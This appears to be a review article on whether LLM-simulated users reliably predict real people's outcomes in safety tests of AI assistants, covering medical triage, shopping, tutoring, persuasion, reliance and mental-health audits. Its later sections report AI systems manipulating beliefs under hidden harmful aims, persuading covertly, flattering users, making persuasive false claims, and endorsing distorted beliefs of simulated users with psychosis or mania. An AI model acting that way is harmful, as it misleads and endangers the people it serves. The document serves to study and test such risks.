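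Hewitt's result is compatible with Li and Ji's. Li and Ji counted an effect of the wrong size as an error, but Hewitt's correlation would be the same if the models exaggerated every effect by the same factor. Li and Ji also included an action, tree planting, where the models' errors were largest.

Even with a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects, a simulation puts some effects in the wrong order. If both sets of effects follow bell curves, it orders about 82% of pairs correctly. Most of the mistakes are between treatments with similar effects, and two successive versions of an assistant often have effects that similar.

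Predictions are also worse when an effect depends on who receives the treatment. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Safety testers often need to measure interactions, such as whether a new warning helps frightened patients as much as calm ones. GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none, which could make a useless safeguard look effective in a safety test.

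Close agreement with human results can be very weak evidence that a simulator reacts as people do when the human effect is tiny. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that tried to change people's intentions. Sonnet's average effects passed a test of agreement registered in advance, but the human effects were only 0.007 and 0.031 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), too small to distinguish from zero. Sonnet's estimate for the first experiment was 0.028, so a simulator that showed no effect at all would have been closer to the human result.

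Hewitt told Miller that simulating an experiment is already a useful way to improve a researcher's intuition before a study with people. Li and Ji likewise accept simulated effects for screening ideas. Hewitt adds that people who use a simulation need to know whether their case is close enough to the cases used to validate the model, and that in most cases they still can't be confident it is. Conversations with an assistant are quite different from the survey experiments. A survey respondent reads a fixed text and answers questions, so a wrong reaction affects only that answer. In a conversation, if a simulated Ruth objects where a real patient would have been relieved, the assistant's next reply changes too, and so does everything after it.

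## Do they predict how well an assistant serves real people?

Simulated users can write and react differently from real people and still lead a tester to the right verdict on an assistant. Researchers test whether they do by having both groups do the same tasks with the same assistants and comparing the results. They have done this for medical advice, online shopping, tutoring and help with writing.

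### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the medical comparison with 1,298 British adults. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose the care they needed on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

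The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the assistants, and then repeated the experiment with simulated patients. They had GPT-4o play every patient and told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge and to describe the symptoms in plain words. It held ten conversations for each pairing of scenario and assistant, 300 in total.

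| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using an assistant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as people with an assistant, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

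The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the real conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

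The second loss came when people chose among the assistant's suggestions. An assistant suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

The assistants made mistakes of their own. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

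The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions but none of the drop in choosing what to do. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that patients choose what to do as well as the assistant does.

The simulated patients also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated psychiatric patients fill in questionnaires, their answers also vary 1.5 to 11 times less than real people's, according to *The Average Patient* (2026).

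Bean and colleagues then checked whether the simulation at least showed which scenarios were hard for real people. For each assistant, they fitted a line across the ten scenarios to predict real people's accuracy from simulated patients' accuracy. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, so when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, real people scored about two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated patients' accuracy didn't usefully predict real people's.

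The low slopes for the course of action are still a little encouraging, because a slope can be low even when simulated patients rank the scenarios correctly. If simulated patients score 0% in one scenario and 100% in another, and real people score 30% and 60%, the slope is only 0.3 even though both groups do worse in the same scenario. But with ten scenarios per assistant, the estimates are very uncertain, and for Command R+ zero is well within the margin of error.

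The simulation also had no control group, so it couldn't have shown the trial's most important result, that people with an assistant did no better than people without one. A control group would have been difficult to add, because a simulated patient with no assistant is still GPT-4o, and instructing it to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. When given the scenario directly, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases.

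The real participants were also acting, using written descriptions of symptoms. Someone who has gallstones knows where it hurts without consulting a description, but may be too frightened to think clearly. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how real patients would do, and it could be too low or too high. The comparison with simulated patients is fairer because both groups worked from the same descriptions.

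The assistants date from 2024, and current ones might ask better questions. The closest study to a repeat is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The four versions that drew out more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, which supports the explanation that patients don't volunteer enough information. However, *SymptomAI* scored the assistant's list of likely diagnoses, not what the patients decided to do.

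*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two specialised chatbots that help people prepare to see a doctor. People who used a specialised chatbot were more likely to say they felt prepared, but feeling prepared doesn't mean they would choose the right care. These two studies can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found between simulated and real patients has narrowed.

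### Shopping in four countries

A simulator may also stand in for some people better than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined this with the shopping tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4o as the assistant throughout.

The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success rates with two other simulators fell in between. A developer who updated the simulator between two tests could easily mistake the roughly nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

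For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks at each of six levels of success, from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four of these 18 tasks each. The measure of disagreement is a calibration error:

Σ wᵢ × |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|

Here Hᵢ is the assistant's success rate with human customers at level i, Sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers at that level, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Taking the difference at each level keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose two levels are equally common, and the assistant succeeds 20% and 80% of the time with simulated customers but 40% and 60% of the time with people. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 20 points.

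The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with an average of 50% with simulated customers, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Its success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated customers, and 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded with them 60% of the time.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates assistants on the hardest tasks, while *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated customers make an assistant's job easier. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the assistant had failed with the simulated customer five times out of five. The assistant's simulated success rate on these tasks was therefore 0%, so any success with real people would make that rate look like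 an underestimate.

Some of those tasks were probably labeled "hardest" because of bad luck. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task will still fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). A second round of simulation would therefore also have scored above 0% on the "hardest" tasks. When the researchers reran the simulation with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level.

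The overall averages don't depend on the sorting in this way, and they agree with the earlier finding that simulated customers are easier to serve. But the difference is only about five points, and reruns with slightly different prompts gave averages from 46.7% to 55.6%. Bad luck may not explain all of the 30.8%, so a few tasks may really be harder with a simulated customer.

The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

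| Group | Age | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups is the best-supported result. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it grew with age, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

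The calibration errors need more caution. Most groups had about 40 people, or roughly 27 conversations at each level. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show an error of about six to eight points. The simulated scores were also the same for every group, so a group the assistant serves badly will tend to look badly simulated too.

Testing with one standard simulated customer has a serious problem: it produces a single success rate, which hides the fact that the assistant fails some customers much more often than others. For example, the assistant took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The simulated figure was 32.2%, too low for the first group and too high for the second.

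Specifying the customer's country in the simulator's prompt did not reliably reduce calibration error. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with real ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and held the assistant alone responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the customer usually caused the failure, for instance by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on how accurately the assistant carries out requests, but real customers might benefit more from an assistant that checks it has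 understood them.

### People and their simulated twins

Seshadri and colleagues tested only one assistant, so their study can't show whether simulated users choose the right one from several. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Meta's Llama model: the ordinary version, one with a description of the user in its prompt, one trained on the preferences of a large and varied group of people, and one trained on the same preferences with an added component for each individual.

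The participants were 530 people from 52 countries who had described their values and rated AI replies two years earlier. They talked to all four versions without knowing which was which, then ranked them. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played a simulated twin of each person, based on their profile. In one condition the twin held its own conversations before ranking the versions, and in the other it read the real person's conversations and ranked those.

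As a group, the twins closely matched people's preferences. The strength of preference for each version, calculated from all the rankings, correlated at 0.98 between people and the twins that held their own conversations, and these twins ranked the four versions in the same order as people did. For twins that read the real conversations, the correlation was 0.99, but they swapped the top two versions, which people had barely separated. However, four versions are very few for a correlation, and a simulator could score highly just by preferring the two trained versions to the other two.

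Individually, the twins did badly:

| Who predicted the person's ranking | Right favourite | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own scores out of 100 | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The last row shows how consistent people are with themselves. Participants both scored and ranked the conversations, and they gave their top score to their top-ranked version only 68.8% of the time. No simulator can be expected to do much better than that, but the twins fell well short of it. Their tau of 0.11 means they put about 55% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

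The twins' bias towards the version listed first shows how poor individual judgements can add up to a good ranking. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first version listed as the best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time, while people chose the first 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order for every ranking, so each version benefited equally often and the bias cancelled out. It would not cancel out if a tester always listed the current assistant first and the new one second.

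Shuffling can't correct differences in the conversations themselves. When asked to discuss something controversial, twins tended to raise standard debates such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, immigration and the war in Gaza. A judge model scored the assistants' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Replies to twins scored 1.25 points higher than replies to people for being opinionated and 0.41 points higher for sycophancy.

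Sycophancy also developed differently over the conversations. With real people, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to bring a more sycophantic response from the other. With twins, a more sycophantic message from the twin was followed by a slightly less sycophantic reply from the assistant. These effects are small, but they mean a simulated test could show flattery levelling off in conversations where real people and assistants would keep reinforcing it.

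Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o with a simple description of each person, and they point out that more advanced simulators exist. Their results are a fair test of common practice but not of the best that simulation can do.

### Tutors and writing assistants

A better description of the user might help. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid participants used one of nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document such as an email or blog post. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users with the same assistants, and a judge model rated those conversations.

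The researchers added a profile of each user, with details such as how long their messages were, how often they asked for clarification and what they already knew. In maths tutoring, this cut the average message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for real users. Agreement with human ratings also improved. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The researchers calculated it after averaging the ratings for each assistant at each difficulty level or for each type of document.

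How strong the agreement looks depends on how many conversations go into each average:

| What the ratings describe | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

In tutoring, averaging removes most of the error, and even the simulator without profiles ranks the nine assistants almost perfectly. In document writing, it ranks them poorly with or without profiles, because people rated most of the assistants about the same. Seven of the nine scored between 8.45 and 8.82, while two small models from Microsoft scored much lower, at 7.45 and 5.92. The simulator that scores 0.37 on ranking scores 0.93 on ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes account of the size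 of the gaps. It separates the two poor assistants from the rest but doesn't put the seven similar ones in the right order. Real users may not have had a stable order for those seven either.

The profiles may also help less in practice, because GPT-4o wrote each one from the same conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. Each profile included how the user expressed feelings such as frustration or enthusiasm. A bad tutor may have frustrated the user, and the profile would then have given the simulator a hint about the rating. Dou and colleagues later used the profiles to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5, but they had no human ratings to check the results for the newer ones, and someone testing a new assistant wouldn't have any either.

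The result of a single conversation is hard to predict, partly because results differ from person to person. When two participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings were more than one point apart in 42% of pairs. In tutoring, when two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one got the right answer in 35% of pairs.

### Rankings, levels and individuals

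These studies support using simulated users to rank assistants that differ a lot, provided that the tester averages over many conversations and shuffles anything that could favour one assistant. They give much less support for ranking closely matched assistants. One set of twins swapped the top two versions, and the simulated writers couldn't rank seven similar assistants.

Absolute scores are much less reliable. Simulated patients chose the right care far more often than real people did, and changing only the simulator moved a shopping assistant's score by nine points. Training simulators on real conversations can reduce such errors. *ChatBench* (2025) found that an untrained simulator greatly overestimated how often people reach the right answer with an assistant's help, because it didn't make the mistakes real users make. After training, its errors on questions it had not seen fell by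 21% to 26%, and its correlation with real results rose by 22 to 26 points.

Trained simulators also seem to be better judges of conversations than prompted ones. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), their ratings were closer to SimulatorArena's human ratings, although they rated only conversations that people had already held. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) argues for basing simulators on real behaviour, and proposes judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained on it works with real people. All of these methods first need data from real users.

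None of these studies gives a tester good grounds for using a simulated user to predict what a particular person will think of an assistant or do with its help. This matters for safety because an assistant can score well on average while failing the few people who describe their symptoms badly.

Kirk and Dou and their colleagues also measured users' opinions of an assistant, which can differ from how well it served them. In the medical trial, people who used GPT-4o chose the right care no more often than the control group and named fewer relevant conditions, yet they were more willing to recommend such assistants for medical questions. A simulator that predicted their ratings perfectly would have favoured an assistant that did not help them.

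## Do they predict persuasion, manipulation and misplaced trust?

In most safety tests, the simulated user only supplies messages, and the tester measures how the real assistant responds. When the harm being tested for is a change in what the user thinks, the simulated user also supplies the result. If Ruth, a simulated user, says after five messages that she is 80% sure she can stop taking her tablets, the simulator produced that figure. If a simulator's answers shift too easily, a harmless assistant will look manipulative, and if they shift too little, the test will miss a real danger.

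### Why not score the assistant's words?

A tester could try to avoid the problem by having a judge model score conversations for manipulative language. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores track real changes in belief. Each of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conditions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally good even when the risk is high.

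The researchers then scored every conversation on nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation. Eight of them had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. All the scores came from GPT-4o, and a newer judge might do better. But even a judge that correctly identifies a manipulative message can misjudge its effect, because the reader may ignore it.

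Shen and colleagues also had four language models forecast each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. The forecast changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, much more strongly than the manipulation scores did. But GPT-4o's forecasts were off by 14.3 points on average, and the other three models' by 15.6 to 16.6. Real ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so forecasting no change for anyone would have been about as accurate as three of the four models.

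These models also had an easier task than a simulated user, because the transcripts contained what the real people had written. One of them, Llama 3.1, made larger errors when GPT-4o's hidden aim was harmful, because it predicted too much change. That kind of error would exaggerate the difference between a manipulative assistant and a benign one.

### Where people start and how far they move

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, studied a single step of persuasion. They had 391 people in Britain rate their stance on a topic on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, read three Reddit comments about it, and then rate their stance again. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Six language models then simulated each participant,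 given the person's demographic details, personality scores and starting stance, along with the same three comments.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average final stance, but they were given the starting stance, which helped a lot because it was already the right answer for everyone who didn't change their mind. When the models had to guess the starting stance from the rest of the persona, all six got the spread of opinion wrong, and their final stances were then wrong too. Testers who invent personas usually leave the model to guess in this way. Ruth's persona gives her age and illness, but the most useful detail for predicting her final belief is how sure she was at the beginning. Leaving out demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way.

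Even with the right starting point, the models' views shifted more often than people's but in smaller steps, and most models took the neutral position too often. An average can hide these differences. Suppose 10 in 100 real people move three steps towards a false belief, while 30 in 100 simulated people move one step. The average shift is the same, but only the real group includes people who went from disagreeing to strongly agreeing.

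The wording of the question also affected some models more than it affected people. Half of the participants saw a negated version of each statement. After reading the comments, Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants lowered their support for basic income by 0.54 of a step when the statement was in favour of it, but by only 0.05 when the statement was against it. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

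### Which arguments change a mind?

Participants in the same study also ranked the three comments by how convincing they found them. The models' rankings had no relation to those of the people they were playing (Kendall's tau was between −0.04 and 0.02). People disagreed a good deal with each other about the comments, so even a good simulator might not have predicted one person's ranking. But the models tended to prefer the same comments whichever person they were playing.

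*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their view. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but the poster had marked only one of them. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

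By design, half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, since a poster can be influenced by a reply without marking it. The reported error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, but GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third.

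A small change to the instructions mattered just as much. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite whether the reply would persuade the poster, instead of telling it to be the poster, its acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. All eight models became harder to persuade under the new instructions. A developer could therefore make the same assistant look dangerously persuasive or almost harmless by changing only the simulated user's instructions.

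The models also responded to different features of an argument than real posters did. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade real posters but less likely to persuade the models, which were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of real posters and 24% of simulated ones, but only about 1% of replies were of that kind, so the size of this gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a simulated test would underestimate how persuasive an assistant is when it appeals to people's guilt or fear.

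Facts strongly affect whether real people change their minds, at least about conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, varying one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate; belief still fell by 9 and 12 points, respectively. The effect weakened sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. A simulated user that responds to persuasion as people do should therefore be hard to persuade when the assistant offers no facts.

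### Giving in to a bare assertion

Some simulated users give in more readily when the assistant offers no facts. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system for tracking beliefs through a conversation. In its standard test, GPT-5 argues against a person's view for four turns, and the person rates their belief from 0 to 100 after each message. About half of the people barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then went part of the way back.

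The researchers compared these people with three simulated users. The first was an ordinary prompted language model, and the second was the same kind of model with a map of related beliefs in its prompt. The third kept a running probability for each of several connected beliefs. For example, the claim that social media are making people stupid was connected to the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span. For this third user, a language model split each persuasive message into separate claims, a formula raised or lowered the probabilities in response, and a language model wrote a reply consistent with the new probabilities.

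| User | Human-likeness (0–100) | Forecasting error (points) | Extra movement after bare assertion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 15.1 | not measured |
| Explicit probabilities | 81.3 | 14.3 | −6.9 |
| Prompted model | 64.7 | 14.5 | +7.6 |
| Prompted model with belief map | 64.2 | 14.5 | +9.8 |

GPT-5.4 scored the user's human-likeness in 50 conversations of each kind, based on the transcripts and the belief ratings. Real people scored only 80, so the scale measures how closely a user matches the traits GPT-5.4 associates with people.

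The forecasting error comes closer to testing predictive validity. For 76 people who discussed the same claim, it measures how far each person's final beliefs were from those of a simulated user who had started with similar beliefs. All three simulators were off by about 14 points, and another real person with similar starting beliefs was off by 15. An advantage of nearly 17 points in human-likeness therefore barely improved forecasting. Moore and colleagues treat this part as a pilot because it covers only one claim.

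To test whether assertion alone would change simulated users' beliefs, the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a script that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The script shifted the beliefs of both prompted models more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the simulated user's belief at 3 out of 100, while the script moved it to 92. The script shifted the beliefs of the user with explicit probabilities less than GPT-5 did. The researchers didn't test the script on real people, but the results of *Just the Facts* make it unlikely that people would find it more persuasive than evidence.

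The prompted models were also sometimes much easier to move in one direction than the other. When the persuader argued that felons should regain the right to vote, the model with the belief map went from 1 to 93, but a version that started at 99 stayed there when the persuader argued against it. In a test of political manipulation, an assistant that argued for restoring the vote would therefore look far more dangerous than one that argued equally well against it.

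These faults affect rankings too. Moore and colleagues tested five current language models and the script, which repeats one sentence, as persuaders, with 405 conversations for each pairing of persuader and simulated user. The script ranked second of six when the simulated user was an ordinary prompted model, first when the prompted model had a belief map, and last when the simulated user kept explicit probabilities. A developer who used either prompted model to check for dangerous persuasion would conclude that the script is more persuasive than at least four of the five language models.

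Testers can check whether simulated users rank models by persuasiveness in the same order as real people do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. However human it seems, a simulated user that ranks these models differently is a poor measure of persuasion.

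### Trusting a confident answer

An assistant can also do harm without arguing, if its users accept answers they should check. In the 2025 study Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including college mathematics and law, and the openings expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same 90 questions to language models.

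Wang and Hu either let a model choose freely or measured the probability it gave to each choice, with the order of the options balanced. With the second method, the best stand-in was Mistral Small, whose reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no differences between subjects would give an error of 4.6 points, and repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

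People's reliance varied only slightly by subject and far more with how certain the agent sounded. The models' errors about the effect of certainty also matter more for safety. The table averages the published rates over the five subjects. The figures for Mistral Small and Qwen 72B are probabilities, and those for Phi-3.5 mini come from free choices.

| Who decides | Strong certainty | Moderate certainty | Weak certainty |
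|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen 72B | 35% | 22% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |

Confident wording raised people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by 32. A developer using Mistral Small to test whether a more confident-sounding version of an assistant will make users stop checking its answers would therefore see less than half of the real effect. Phi-3.5 mini would show even less, because it relied on most answers whatever the agent's tone. Mistral Small and Qwen 72B still ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, because they relied more on confident answers.

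Giving Phi-3.5 mini's simulated users varied personas reduced its error in overall reliance from 37.8 points to 20.0, but increased its error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 points to 17.2. A developer who checked only overall reliance would have concluded that the personas helped.

These results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may do better. The human data are also limited. The original study published only 15 average rates, not each person's choices, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which questions went with which wording. Their 3.5-point figure for a repeat of the human study assumes that every choice was independent, though each person made many. Participants also did not see the complete answers, so the rates measure trust in general, not how often it was misplaced.

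### Two human experiments to forecast

Two large experiments from 2026 provide clear results for simulators to reproduce. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a nonpolitical topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

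A simulator could easily get that order right without reacting as people do. A harder test is whether the AI's lead disappears under the same conditions as it does with real people. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. A simulated user could react to the shorter messages, but a delay of a minute and a half has no effect on a language model.

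Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and the human participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A simulator like Luna, which objected mostly when the assistant was wrong, would probably resist falsehoods that real people accept, making a dishonest assistant look less persuasive than it is.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Li and Ji found that simulated users' actions tend to follow their beliefs too closely. Forecasting donations would therefore test whether simulated users get the link between belief and action right, which forecasting opinions alone does not.

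When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. No time passes for a simulated user between messages, so if a tester tells it that months have gone by, its answer will be a guess about how much a person would forget.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) presents a different difficulty. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single openly persuasive conversation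 moved it by 21 points.

Secrecy is probably not the main reason for the difference, since disclosing the attempt did not detectably change the effect in *Just the Facts*. More likely, many participants seldom mentioned the policy and so saw few of the arguments. If a tester gives a simulated user a view on the policy and an opening message about it, exposure is no longer limited in this way, and the simulation will resemble the open conversation. To forecast the 1-point effect, a simulator would have to predict how often people raise the policy during eight weeks of everyday use, such as asking about recipes and emails. The survey experiments that GPT-4 forecast so well in Hewitt's study did not require this prediction, because every participant read the text.

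## What do they show about mental-health harm and emotional dependence?

An assistant can hurt a vulnerable person without persuading them of anything. It can agree with a depressed man that he is a burden to his family, or help a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) plan more thorough checks of her locks.

To show mental-health harm, a test with simulated users needs separate evidence for each of three claims: the simulated user resembles a patient, the assistant's replies are unsafe, and a real person who received such replies would be harmed. A test can be called "clinically validated" when clinicians have checked only one of these claims.

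### Thirty vulnerable users and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a distorted belief, reassurance, or approval for something risky. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which includes a strong fear of being abandoned.

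The SIM-VAIL test looks for loops in which ordinary support reinforces an illness, as when repeated reassurance leads a person with OCD to keep seeking more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 simulated users, each of whom talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns per conversation. A judge model scored the chatbots' behaviour in these 810 conversations from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

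The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Grok 4 had the worst average score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The chatbots' behaviour was less concerning with simulated users who had the same six aims but no mental illness.

Scores also got worse as conversations went on, but the simulated users may have caused part of this. According to the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, these users are instructed to steer the conversation towards their aim without stating it. One manic user, for example, presents large financial bets or sudden career changes as obviously right, to see whether the chatbot "implicitly blesses" them.

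To find out how much the chatbot contributed, Weilnhammer and colleagues took about 500 conversations and replaced the first reply in each that scored 7 or more with a safer one. They then continued both the original and edited versions. The chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points better after the safer reply, so one bad reply does make later ones worse, but only modestly. Making the user's preceding message calmer also made the chatbot's reply safer, so pressure from the simulated user matters too.

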